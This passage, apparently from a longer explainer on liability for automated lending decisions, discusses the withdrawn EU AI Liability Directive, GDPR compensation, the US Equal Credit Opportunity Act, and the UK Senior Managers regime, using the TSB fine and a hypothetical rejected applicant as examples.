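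In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The applicant would still have needed to show that the company broke a duty of care. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would abandon the proposal because negotiators were unlikely to agree, and it later withdrew it.

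The most promising remaining basis for a claim in the EU is probably the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of data protection law. Companies must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. The Sunday applicant could argue that the lender failed to do this when it substituted the highest balance for a missing limit, and that they lost the flat as a result. The lender would blame the other bank, and might add that the applicant should have waited for the loan before paying a deposit. An applicant with an accurate file and a 12% risk of default has no such argument if the lender followed the procedures, because no breach caused the loss.

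US borrowers can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over a defective refusal notice as well as over discrimination. They can seek their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but they would need to connect the violation to the money they lost.

### Duties for a named manager

A fine on the company may not affect the people who set the cut-off. The UK addresses this in financial services with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms, including consumer lenders. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers to account because committees had made so many of the decisions.

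The regime starts by making firms write down who is in charge of what. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm then breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can take action against a senior manager by showing that:

- the manager was responsible for the activity in question at the time
- the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach

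Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators involved, says that any use of AI in a firm's business falls within some senior manager's responsibilities. For a lending model, that manager is likely to be the chief risk officer or whoever runs the lending business.

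A case about an IT failure shows how the regime might work for lending. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other regulator, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the outside supplier running the migration. He was responsible for checking that the supplier was ready, even though he hadn't written the faulty software, and he relied on the supplier's assurances without enough scrutiny.

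Suppose a vendor tells a British lender that its model handles incomplete credit reports well, and the chief risk officer never asks for evidence. If this leads the lender to break a rule, the regulator has a named person to question. The officer can't answer that the committee decided, because the statement of responsibilities assigns the activity to the officer. This partly solves the problem of many hands. It also gives the officer a personal reason to find out how the model treats empty fields before the lender starts using it.

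The regime makes a manager personally liable only if the firm has broken a requirement, so a strict but lawful cut-off doesn't make anyone liable, however many good payers it excludes. The manager answers to the regulator and not to the person refused, so the Sunday applicant couldn't use the regime to get an explanation, a new decision or the lost deposit.
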